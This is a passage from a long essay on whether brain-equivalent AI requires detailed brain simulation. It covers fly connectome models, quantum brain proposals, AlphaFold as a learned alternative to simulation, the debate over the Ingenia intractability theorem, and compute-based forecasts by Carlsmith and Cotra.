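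This is impressive for a model with no ion channels, no dendrites and only one freely adjusted setting. But feeding and grooming are reflexes, and the path from sensor to muscle can be just a few neurons long, so a map of the connections can predict much of the response. The simulated neurons are also silent until stimulated, whereas many real ones are always active. The model has no hormones or neuropeptides, so it cannot reproduce the way hunger makes a fly accept weaker sugar. Its synapses never change, so it cannot learn that a smell predicts food.

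Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system in the same year. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with connections taken from the wiring diagram. The diagram did not show how strong each type of connection is or how quickly each type of cell responds, which left 734 unknown values. The team found them by training the network to estimate movement in video clips, as a flying insect has to do.

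The team never trained the network on recordings from flies, yet its neurons' responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, the cells that detect light edges, dark edges or motion in real flies also did so in the model. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* presents the result as part of a continuing debate over how much a wiring diagram reveals about function. In a post for Machine Learning for Science (2024), the team acknowledged that the model leaves out glial cells, electrical synapses and neuromodulation.

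More recent work has extended this approach from sensing to movement. In 2025 Sarah Pugliese and colleagues simulated the wiring of the fly's nerve cord, which controls its legs. A steady signal from one type of brain neuron produced a walking rhythm in the simulated leg circuits, and they traced the rhythm to a core of three neurons. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual fly body that could walk, groom and feed. The brain model selected the actions, but separate control programs moved the legs.

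In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of others that had the same connections but neurons with different properties. Two such networks could perform the same task while their individual neurons behaved quite differently, so knowing the wiring can still leave the activity of individual neurons uncertain. Recording from a small fraction of the neurons was often enough to remove that uncertainty. Simple model neurons may therefore need some measurements from living tissue to behave correctly, but perhaps not from every cell.

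### Quantum proposals

All of these models use classical physics. A few scientists have proposed that thinking depends on quantum states that extend across many molecules. The best-known version comes from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, who argue that these states occur in microtubules, the thin protein tubes that help give a cell its shape.

If they were right, the amount of computation would grow exponentially with the number of molecules simulated, because each extra two-state molecule doubles the number of amplitudes, and a neuron's microtubules contain many millions of protein units. A large quantum computer might still be able to run the simulation, but not under Penrose's theory, which holds that the physics involved cannot be computed at all.

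Quantum effects would make the computation needed to simulate a brain grow exponentially only if the joint state of many particles lasted long enough to influence whether neurons fire. Smaller effects can be simulated without this growth. For example, quantum mechanics determines how fast an ion passes through a channel, but a model can represent the result as a single measured rate.

Joint quantum states in the brain are fragile because every collision with a water molecule or passing ion disturbs them. Physicists call the resulting loss of quantum behaviour decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that decoherence would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule and as little as 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a neuron that was both firing and not firing. Thought takes place over thousandths to tenths of a second, so even his longest estimate is ten billion times shorter than the fastest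 of these processes.

In 2002, Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had analysed a different microtubule arrangement from the theory's, and that by a corrected calculation the quantum states would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They added that ordered water and a surrounding gel might protect the states for 10⁻² seconds or longer. The correction narrows the gap a great deal, but the longest times depend on protective effects that nobody has demonstrated in living neurons. Nor has anyone found a mental task that a model can perform only if it includes joint quantum states. Until somebody does, there is little reason to add exponential growth to the estimates.

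### Which functions coarse models can reproduce

Simple neuron models have succeeded most clearly on fast functions with well-mapped circuits. They reproduce a fly's feeding and grooming reflexes, how its eyes detect motion, and the main responses of a mouse's visual cortex to patterns. The simulated cerebellum described earlier also produced a realistic eye reflex. In each case, a model at or near level 4 of the roadmap was enough to reproduce the main behaviour, although detailed neurons sometimes matched the recordings more closely.

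It is harder to judge how much detail learning needs. Simple rules, such as strengthening a simulated synapse when the two cells it connects fire together, reproduce many laboratory results. But lasting memories also depend on the production of proteins, since animals given drugs that block it soon after training often fail to remember what they learned. A model has to represent this process, and no experiment has yet settled how much detail that requires. It might need only one extra number per synapse to record whether a change has become permanent, or it might need to simulate dozens of interacting proteins.

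Hunger, mood and sleep depend on hormones and neuropeptides, so a simulation that models only spikes, with fixed settings, won't reproduce them correctly. Work on the roundworm, where many signals travel outside the connections in the wiring diagram, suggests that such a simulation may leave out a lot. But most of these chemicals act over seconds or hours, so a program can update them far less often than voltages. The main obstacle to including them is finding out where each chemical goes and what it does there.

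Brain simulations provide no evidence about how much biological detail language, planning and abstract reasoning need. No simulation built from biological data can do any of these things at any level of detail, so researchers cannot remove a mechanism and see whether the ability survives. Spikes and a few learning rules may be enough, or human reasoning may require detailed chemistry in every dendrite. Premise 2 remains open between levels 4 and 6, where most of the Oxford workshop's participants expected the answer to lie.

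Fruit flies offer a more practical test. A fly can learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock, and researchers have mapped the circuit where dopamine changes the relevant synapses. Researchers could give a simulated fly simple neurons and one dopamine-based learning rule, train it on the same smells and compare its choices with those of living flies over several days. If the simulated fly forgot too quickly or confused smells that real flies can tell apart, they could add neuropeptides, glia or protein chemistry one at a time and see which additions corrected the mistakes.

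## Learning a cheaper model instead of simulating

Premise 3 says that a machine can match human cognition only by reproducing the brain's physical processes. This would follow from a general rule that nobody can predict what a complicated natural system will do without simulating it in detail. Proteins are a good test of that rule, because simulating one takes an enormous amount of computation, yet biologists can now predict its shape with a learned model. A learned model is a program trained on examples of what a system does, and it predicts new cases without computing the steps the system goes through.

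### Levinthal's count and the hardness proofs

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Its folded shape largely determines what it does in a cell. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen found that some proteins refold on their own after being unfolded, and concluded that the order of the amino acids determines the shape. He also proposed that the chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on the forces between atoms and on their random motion.

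In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find this shape by trying every possibility. A chain of 150 amino acids can twist in about 300 places, and with ten possible settings for each, it has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024) gives the same number for a typical protein. Trying them all at 10¹³ shapes per second would take about 3 × 10²⁷⁹ years, yet many proteins fold within milliseconds.

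A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. There are about 10³⁰⁶ ways to order 170 names, yet any computer can alphabetise them in an instant. Proteins avoid searching through every possible shape because parts of the chain can settle separately. Someone guessing whole combinations would almost certainly never open a lock with 300 dials, but if each dial stuck at the right digit, 3,000 turns would be enough. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated that even a modest energy penalty for wrong local arrangements of the chain would let a protein fold in a realistic time.

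Proofs of NP-hardness are better evidence that the problem is difficult, though most concern simplified proteins. In the HP model, each amino acid is either H, which avoids water, or P, which does not, and the chain runs along the lines of a grid. The best fold has the most pairs of adjacent H's, not counting neighbours along the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding it on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard. They showed how to turn a packing puzzle into a chain whose H's can form a perfect cube only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for folding every chain would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

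### The cost of simulating one fold

Simulating a protein in atomic detail is possible for small proteins that fold quickly. With the water around it, such a protein might come to 20,000 atoms. If it folds in a millisecond, a simulation with two-femtosecond steps and 10,000 operations per atom at each step takes:

20,000 atoms × 10,000 operations × 5 × 10¹¹ steps = 10²⁰ operations

El Capitan could do that much arithmetic in a minute, but the steps have to run in order, so most of the machine would be idle. D. E. Shaw Research builds special computers for this work. Its third design, Anton 3, simulates around 200 microseconds per day for a system of this size, so the millisecond takes about five days. Some proteins need a second to fold, which would take Anton 3 almost 14 years to simulate.

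### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, which Hassabis's company Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. Biologists give it the order of the amino acids, and it searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. A neural network combines these clues with patterns learned from known structures and calculates a position for every atom. The network improves its answer by feeding it back in several times, but these drafts are not stages of folding. Carlos Outeiral and colleagues (2022) found that the intermediate structures from several prediction programs were a poor guide to how real proteins fold.

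DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Measuring a single structure could take years. Hassabis put the number of structures at about 170,000 in his lecture and at about 150,000 in a later interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which programs predict structures that biologists have measured but not yet published, AlphaFold's typical error was about the width of an atom. The organisers declared structure prediction solved for single proteins.

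The program needs far less computation than simulation, even counting its training. The final training run used 128 processor cores for about eleven days. At their top speed, that is about 7 × 10²¹ operations, enough to simulate about 70 of the millisecond folds above. DeepMind then used the program to predict structures for around 200 million proteins. At five days each, Anton 3 would have needed 2.7 million years to simulate that many, even if they all folded in a millisecond.

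Not all of these predictions are reliable. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score, and in human proteins only 58% scored high enough to count as confident. Many of the rest are in parts of the chain that have no fixed shape.

### Why the hardness proofs did not apply

AlphaFold doesn't contradict Berger and Leighton's theorem. The theorem covers every possible chain, including chains that a mathematician designs to encode a puzzle. Biologists want the shapes of chains that occur in living things, and natural selection has favoured chains that fold reliably.

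AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes from examples partly because evolution makes new proteins by altering old ones. Most proteins therefore belong to families that share a general shape, and a program can learn a lot about one member from the others. AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. Reliable folding alone would not have been enough, because a rule can work every time and still be impossible to guess from examples, as Turing's 1,000-unit program was meant to show.

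AlphaFold also solves an easier problem than the one in the theorem. The theorem is about finding a protein's lowest-energy shape, while AlphaFold predicts the shape the protein actually takes. For example, serpins, a family of proteins that block certain enzymes, fold into a higher-energy shape and stay in it until they catch an enzyme. A program can therefore predict the shape they fold into without finding the lowest-energy one.

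Timothy B. Lee's point about protein folding still holds for simulation, since nobody has found a much faster way to follow a protein atom by atom. But a learned model can find the protein's final shape without that simulation.

### Protein motion and weather

Thinking unfolds over time, so a protein's motion is a closer comparison to it than the protein's final shape. Learned models are less successful at predicting motion. Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2's output as essentially a static snapshot. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) found that AlphaFold predicted both folds for about 35% of the switching proteins that had probably been in its training data, but for only one of seven that had not.

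AlphaFold 3, the next version, predicts how proteins bind to each other and to smaller molecules. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether such programs had learned the physics of binding. They took a protein with a pocket that holds ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with others that should no longer hold ATP. The programs still tended to put the ATP in the same place. They had apparently learned where ATP usually goes, which works well for natural proteins but fails for altered ones.

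Other learned models predict a range of shapes. BioEmu, which a Microsoft Research team published in 2025, generates thousands of plausible structures per hour on one graphics processor and estimates how much time a protein spends in each. Its estimates come close to those of simulations that take at least ten thousand times as much computation. But BioEmu does not predict the order in which the shapes occur or how long each change takes. Training it also required simulations, which covered more than 200 milliseconds of protein motion, but people can now use the model on proteins that nobody has simulated.

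Programs trained to predict the forces between atoms, such as the 2026 model by Liu, Wang and Shen described earlier, reduce the computation in each step of a simulation but not the number of steps. Hassabis hopes eventually to model a whole yeast cell, but says AlphaFold 3 handles molecules only in pairs, while a cell involves cascades of interactions among many more.

Weather forecasting shows that a learned model can also follow a process over time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its physics-based program since February 2025, and in July of that year it added a version that produces many possible forecasts. The centre reports that the learned model is up to 20% more accurate on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Chaos prevents it from predicting individual storms weeks ahead. The learned model also depends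 on simulation, because it was trained on records of past weather that a physics-based program reconstructed from measurements.

### Hassabis's conjecture

At the end of his Nobel lecture, Hassabis conjectured that any pattern found in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. He was generalizing from AlphaFold and from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to search, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and examined only those. In both cases, DeepMind did a great deal of computation in advance to build a model, which then made each new problem much easier to solve.

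If the conjecture is true and human thinking counts as a natural pattern, then an ordinary computer could learn to think like a person without copying a brain's physics, and premise 3 is false.

In the 2026 interview, Hassabis explained the conjecture by saying that most things in nature, such as a cell's behaviour, a mountain's shape or a planet's orbit, have a stable structure that has survived over time, which suggests a pattern that a neural network could learn. He also stated the conjecture more cautiously than in 2024, when he had written of any pattern in nature, saying this time that "maybe in the limit" a classical system could simulate or learn most natural systems.

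The argument from stability is weakened by the fact that something stable may still be an accident that has to be recorded piece by piece. The pebbles on a sheltered beach may lie in the same places for years, but nobody could work out their positions by studying other beaches. Similarly, a person's memory of a particular afternoon can last for decades, but no amount of data about other people would reveal it.

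Ciphers are clearer counterexamples. Engineers design them so that nobody without the secret key can predict the output for a new input, even after seeing millions of examples. If ciphers are as secure as cryptographers believe, no efficient learning algorithm can model them. Ciphers are human inventions, but people are part of nature, and some can encrypt a message with pencil and paper. To exclude ciphers as unnatural, Hassabis would need a definition of "natural" that does not simply mean "learnable".

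Quantum systems are harder to judge. A classical computer apparently cannot reproduce the output of a large random quantum circuit, but such circuits seem rare outside laboratories. In more ordinary materials, experimental data can replace some of the calculation. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that a classical program can efficiently predict certain properties of a quantum material in its lowest-energy state after training on measurements of similar materials. If a widely accepted conjecture is true, no classical program could do this equally well without data. The result supports Hassabis's view, but only for the class of materials the proof covers.

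Hassabis suggested that success with quantum systems might have consequences for P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly find the answer to every problem whose answers it can quickly check. He suspects that it cannot. AlphaFold is no evidence either way, because the question concerns the hardest cases and AlphaFold works on cases that evolution has selected. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, makes a similar distinction by describing a world in which AI provides most of the practical benefits of quickly solving NP problems while ciphers remain unbroken.

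### The Ingenia theorem

A theorem about machine learning seems to rule out applying Hassabis's conjecture to human thought. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that creating a human-like system by learning from data is intractable. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and even that a computer might be able to run the right program quickly, but they claim that finding that program would take an infeasible amount of computation.

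They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, without errors or bias, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* that fits within a memory limit *K* and satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

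Here *s* is a situation whose description takes up to *n* binary digits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr. Ingenia's method needs only a similarly small probability of producing such a program.

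The proof uses a result from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, in which Hirahara (2022) proved that a problem van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. The input is a collection of strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which case holds.

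The proof then shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve this puzzle:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run it many times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

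Each step takes polynomial time, so the procedure would quickly solve an NP-hard problem. The conclusion depends on the assumption that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, even one that uses random numbers and occasionally makes mistakes. Most computer scientists believe this assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it carefully. They extend this conclusion to individual abilities, such as language, reasoning and perception.

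### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the University of Toronto computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in step 2. The examples in the informal version of AI-by-Learning come from human behaviour, but those in the proof come from Perfect-vs-Chance and can follow any pattern. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the strings in the puzzle. It then couldn't be used to solve the puzzle, so there would be no contradiction.

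Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Someone playing chess nearly always makes a legal move, and the scenes people look at contain edges, surfaces and objects. The theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every possible pattern within the memory limit. This is much less surprising than a limit on learning human behaviour would be, because computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are too hard to learn.

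Guerzhoy also tests the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs used to train programs to name the object in a picture. A neural network learned to do this well in 2012. But if we replace "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising ImageNet pictures", every step stays the same, and the conclusion is that learning to recognise the pictures is intractable.

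Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that the theorem is compatible with success in simple situations and implies only that the work grows too fast as situations become more complicated. But a typical ImageNet classifier receives 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, or about 1.2 million bits. If a situation that takes that many bits to describe still counts as simple, the theorem gives no reason to think the situations people deal with are too complicated.

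The low standard in the theorem also makes its conclusion hard to believe. There are about 10¹⁴¹ strings of 100 letters, and hardly any of them are sensible replies to a given question. A chatbot that gave one sensible reply in a thousand would beat random choice by an enormous factor, and existing chatbots reply sensibly far more often than that. Defending the conclusion would require showing that this advantage disappears as situations get longer.

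Another weakness is that a simple rule predicts every label in the hard cases from Hirahara's paper. The label depends only on whether the number of 1s at certain positions in the string is odd. A computer can find this rule quickly by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, but deciding whether a much shorter program could predict the same labels is NP-hard.

The rule is short. Recording which of the *n* positions matter takes *n* bits, so these cases are hard only if Dr. Ingenia's whole program has to be shorter than roughly one description of a situation. With a little more memory, she could solve every case the proof relies on. Real AI programs are far longer than such a description. A thousand words of English take about 50,000 bits as plain text, while a language model with ten billion 16-bit parameters takes 160 billion.

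Hirahara notes that nobody has proved learning to be NP-hard when the learner may return any efficient program, and that such a proof faces serious obstacles. Ciphers provide examples of functions that seem too hard to learn even with that freedom. To repair the theorem using ciphers, someone would have to show that human behaviour contains something like a cipher, and that a machine must reproduce it to count as human-like.

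Guerzhoy considers a repair of this kind, in which a person encrypts a message with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers that she adds to the letters. Neither people nor machines could learn to predict the result without seeing the pad, so a machine that fails lacks no human ability. If the pad is part of the data, the task is easy. A convincing repair would need to find behaviour that is worth learning but impossible to learn, and to define "human-like" precisely enough for a proof.

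It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, usually assume that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the frame. No bias helps with every pattern, but one that suits human behaviour could make that behaviour learnable. Guerzhoy's *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive* describes a comparable case in programs that solve NP-hard logic puzzles. These programs work well on some types of input and badly on others, and no theory fully explains what makes one good.

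*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's objection in 2026. That same year, van Rooij and Guest published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which repeats the claim that scaling AI up to human cognition is intractable but doesn't answer the objection about arbitrary patterns.

A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from human origins. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This doesn't quite answer the theorem, because evolution did not work by imitating examples of human behaviour. Children are a better example. A child learns to talk and act like the people around her, and she hears at most about 100 million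 words by her early teens. Her brain took evolution a very long time to produce, so engineers may not easily find an equally good inductive bias. But her success shows that, with the right inductive bias, human-like behaviour can be learned from a modest amount of data.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Aaronson mentioned in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). This major result in complexity theory raised the question of whether the theorem's assumption still holds. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of short logical conditions all hold.

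The refutation does not affect the Ingenia theorem. Hirahara's proof does not use the hypothesis, and the theorem needs only the weaker assumption that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. Some functions, such as 2^√*n*, grow more slowly than any true exponential but faster than any polynomial.

The refutation does make it riskier to call a problem hopeless only because it is NP-hard. With *n* = 400, a method that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10¹²⁰, while one that takes 2^√*n* needs about a million. At *n* = 10,000, the second method needs about 10³⁰ steps and is impractical too. Van Rooij and colleagues say that the resources needed will be astronomical for situations of real-world complexity. Even if their proof applied to human behaviour, they could not work out from NP-hardness alone how complex a situation must be for that to happen.

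### Data about brains and behaviour

AlphaFold's training data paired each protein's sequence with its measured shape. The equivalent for people would be a large collection of complete human brain scans, each paired with a record of what the person could do and remember. No such collection exists, since nobody has mapped even one human brain at the level of synapses. The largest detailed maps from mammals cover about a cubic millimetre. One, a map of mouse visual cortex published in 2025, also includes activity recordings from about 75,000 neurons.

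Learned models of brain tissue work fairly well where there are recordings to train on. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on neuron activity in mice watching films. It could predict how the neurons would respond to new kinds of images, and adapting it to another mouse took little extra data. Running it takes far less computation than simulating the neurons' ion channels. But it predicts only how the visual cortex reacts to pictures, which is a small part of what a mouse's brain does.

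People's behaviour is much better recorded than their brains. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). But these data contain people's outputs without most of their inputs. Unlike a protein's shape, which its sequence largely determines, a letter depends on things its writer saw, remembered and decided not to mention. Records of behaviour are therefore not enough to copy a particular person's memories, as in the earlier example of the diary.

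A machine with human abilities does not need those memories. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that behaviour can't reveal how the mind works, because different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. They give the example of sorting, where a list comes out in the same order whether a computer swaps neighbouring items or inserts each item in its proper place. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind. But it also counts against premise 3, because if several methods can do the same job, a machine can do it without using the brain's method.

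A model can also learn more from behaviour that includes the steps between a question and its answer. Suppose a program has to learn to tell whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a long string is odd, without being told which positions. This is extremely hard for standard neural networks to learn from the final answers alone. In 2022 Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved that a network can learn it efficiently if the examples show the running result after each of those positions. People often write down such steps in calculations, proofs and computer programs. Guerzhoy makes the same point about people who work through an algorithm on paper.

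Some tasks do not require human examples. Hassabis and Manyika say that present methods suit problems with a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to produce more, and a clear measure of success. Go meets all three conditions, because a program can play against itself and the rules determine who won. Mathematics often does too, since a computer can check a formal proof. In these cases a machine can improve through practice and surpass the people it first learned from. AI-by-Learning leaves out this possibility because it rewards a program only for doing what people do.

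Much human work doesn't meet these conditions. A nurse who calms a frightened patient responds to his face, his voice and what she knows about him, and most of this is never recorded. It may take weeks to find out whether she did the right thing, and nobody can rerun the conversation to see if another approach would have worked better. A learned model therefore has little data to learn from. Recordings of many such conversations, together with how the patients fared, would provide at least some of the missing information, but adding the chemistry of the nurse's neurons to the model would not.

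## What simulation cost implies for forecasts of brain-equivalent AI

Forecasters have long used the human brain to estimate how much computing power a learned model needs to run. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated when affordable computers would match the brain's FLOP/s. Later forecasters also included the computation needed to train the model, then used trends in prices and spending to estimate when a company could afford it.

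Forecasts of when AI will match the brain depend on how much of the brain's physics the forecaster thinks a machine must reproduce. Existing hardware is enough if the machine only has to reproduce the signals that pass between neurons, but no known technology could do it if every atom must be simulated.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith made a widely used estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software and enough memory. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

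He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would replace the steel, but a better design might need fewer. Like the simulations of the 6502 chip, the brain can show that some amount of computation is enough without showing that a machine needs that much.

Carlsmith used four methods. The table gives the main results from his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

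| Method | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Model the signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from the retina, using Moravec's simple model | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scale up from the retina, using neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up from image recognition in the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit on what 20 watts can compute | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
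| Compare the brain's internal communication with a supercomputer's | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

He gave the most weight to the first method, which assumes that a process inside a cell affects a task only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. The calculation for synapses is:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough to add a synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving cell, and the higher figure allows for complications. Carlsmith chose a low firing rate because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that if every neuron averaged 1.8 spikes per second, the spikes would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

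Carlsmith allowed another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as his estimate for synapses. He guessed that learning would also fit within this range, and that hormones, glia and other signals would add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise. Some of the experts he consulted disagreed.

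The visual cortex provides a rough check. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, takes about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, so recognising ten pictures a second takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumed that matching human vision would take a hundred times as much compute, and that this kind of recognition uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, although he called these assumptions "very made-up".

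The physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Sandberg got 1.6 × 10²² from the same principle because he used less than half the correct minimum energy. Neither figure is a strict ceiling on the FLOP/s a computer would need, since the brain may not work by anything like floating-point operations.

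The fourth method uses AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, which estimates how many times per second signals cross the brain's synapses. It multiplies the number of synapses by their firing rate and gets 18 trillion to 640 trillion crossings per second. Supercomputers that can move data at that rate typically perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Why the estimate is far below detailed simulation

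Carlsmith's best guess is a thousandth of the computing power that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives for a network of spiking neurons, and a ten-millionth of its figure for neurons divided into compartments. Much of the difference arises because the roadmap counts at least a thousand updates per second for every synapse, while Carlsmith counts one only when a spike arrives, as in an event-driven simulation. He also leaves out the thousands of compartments in each neuron.

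Unlike Sandberg and Bostrom, who wanted to copy a brain, Carlsmith wanted only to match its performance, so he could also leave out any detail that doesn't affect the output. His range is far too low for exact simulation, as he acknowledges. It might also be too low for brain-equivalent AI if the chemistry inside neurons affects their signals in ways that no simple formula can capture.

Carlsmith found that experts often disagreed about where the burden of proof lies. Some started with simple models and asked for evidence that anything more was necessary. Others assumed all the biology mattered until somebody showed otherwise. Because experiments have not settled this, the starting assumption can change the estimate by many powers of ten.

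Later writers still use figures in his range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as its human benchmark. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as a unit, but warns that this much computing power would not necessarily reproduce a human mind.

### Cotra's forecast

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the brain estimate in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, to forecast when a company could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). Such AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, she considered six ways of using biology to estimate how much computation the training would take.

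| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | training is like growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | feedback arrives within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | feedback takes from minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
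| Neural network, long horizon | feedback takes from days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | training takes as much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures were too low.

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's estimated computing speed by 32 years, so an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra settled on a much higher median, partly because things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

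The three neural network anchors assume that running the model takes about as much computing power as a brain uses. They differ in the horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but for one that runs a company, it might take years to tell whether a decision was good. The longer the horizon, the more computation it takes to evaluate each change.

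To get a date, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would eventually reach 1% of the biggest economy's output. These gains multiply. For example, training GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, so a system that needed 10³⁵ FLOP would require a combined gain of 10¹². If the combined gain were 3.6-fold a year, that would take about 22 years.

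Cotra's full model, in which growth slows over time, gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052.

### Rerunning evolution

Cotra based the evolution anchor on about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with a brain like a roundworm's. The anchor's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly 600 million years comes to only about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal. Modelling a roundworm with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron takes about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, which would raise the total to 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. The level of detail therefore affects this anchor as much as it affects a brain simulation. The total also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings.

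Winfield estimated the energy that artificial evolution would use. Simulating a simple robot with a worm-sized neural network takes about 9 joules an hour, about 2,000 times what a very small animal uses. He scaled this up to a human-sized network, allowed for longer tests, and estimated that simulating and testing one individual would take 10¹⁷ joules. He then multiplied by a million to cover populations, generations, other species and failed attempts, a factor he called very optimistic. The result was 10²³ joules, or about 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

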